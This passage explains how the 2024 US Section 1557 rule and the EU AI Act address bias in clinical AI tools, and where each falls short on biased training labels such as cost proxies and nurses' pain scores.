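American law on discrimination by clinical tools focuses on the tools' inputs. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule prohibits hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, it also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

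The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer's team examined did not use race, so a search for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The general ban still covers such a tool, but a hospital would need to ask the developer what the model predicts to discover the problem, and the duty to search does not mention labels.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to manage how they label data and to state what they assume the data measure. They must also examine the data for bias that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and their datasets must be as free of errors as possible. A developer who trains such a system on nurses' records of patients' pain would therefore have to state the assumption that these records measure pain.

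The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate check, which Ceccon and colleagues say creates legal uncertainty for developers. It is also unclear what an error is. A nurse's pain score of 5 can accurately record her opinion and still be the wrong label for the patient's pain, so a developer could fix every typing mistake in the dataset without removing the bias.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In the United States, the FDA has listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).
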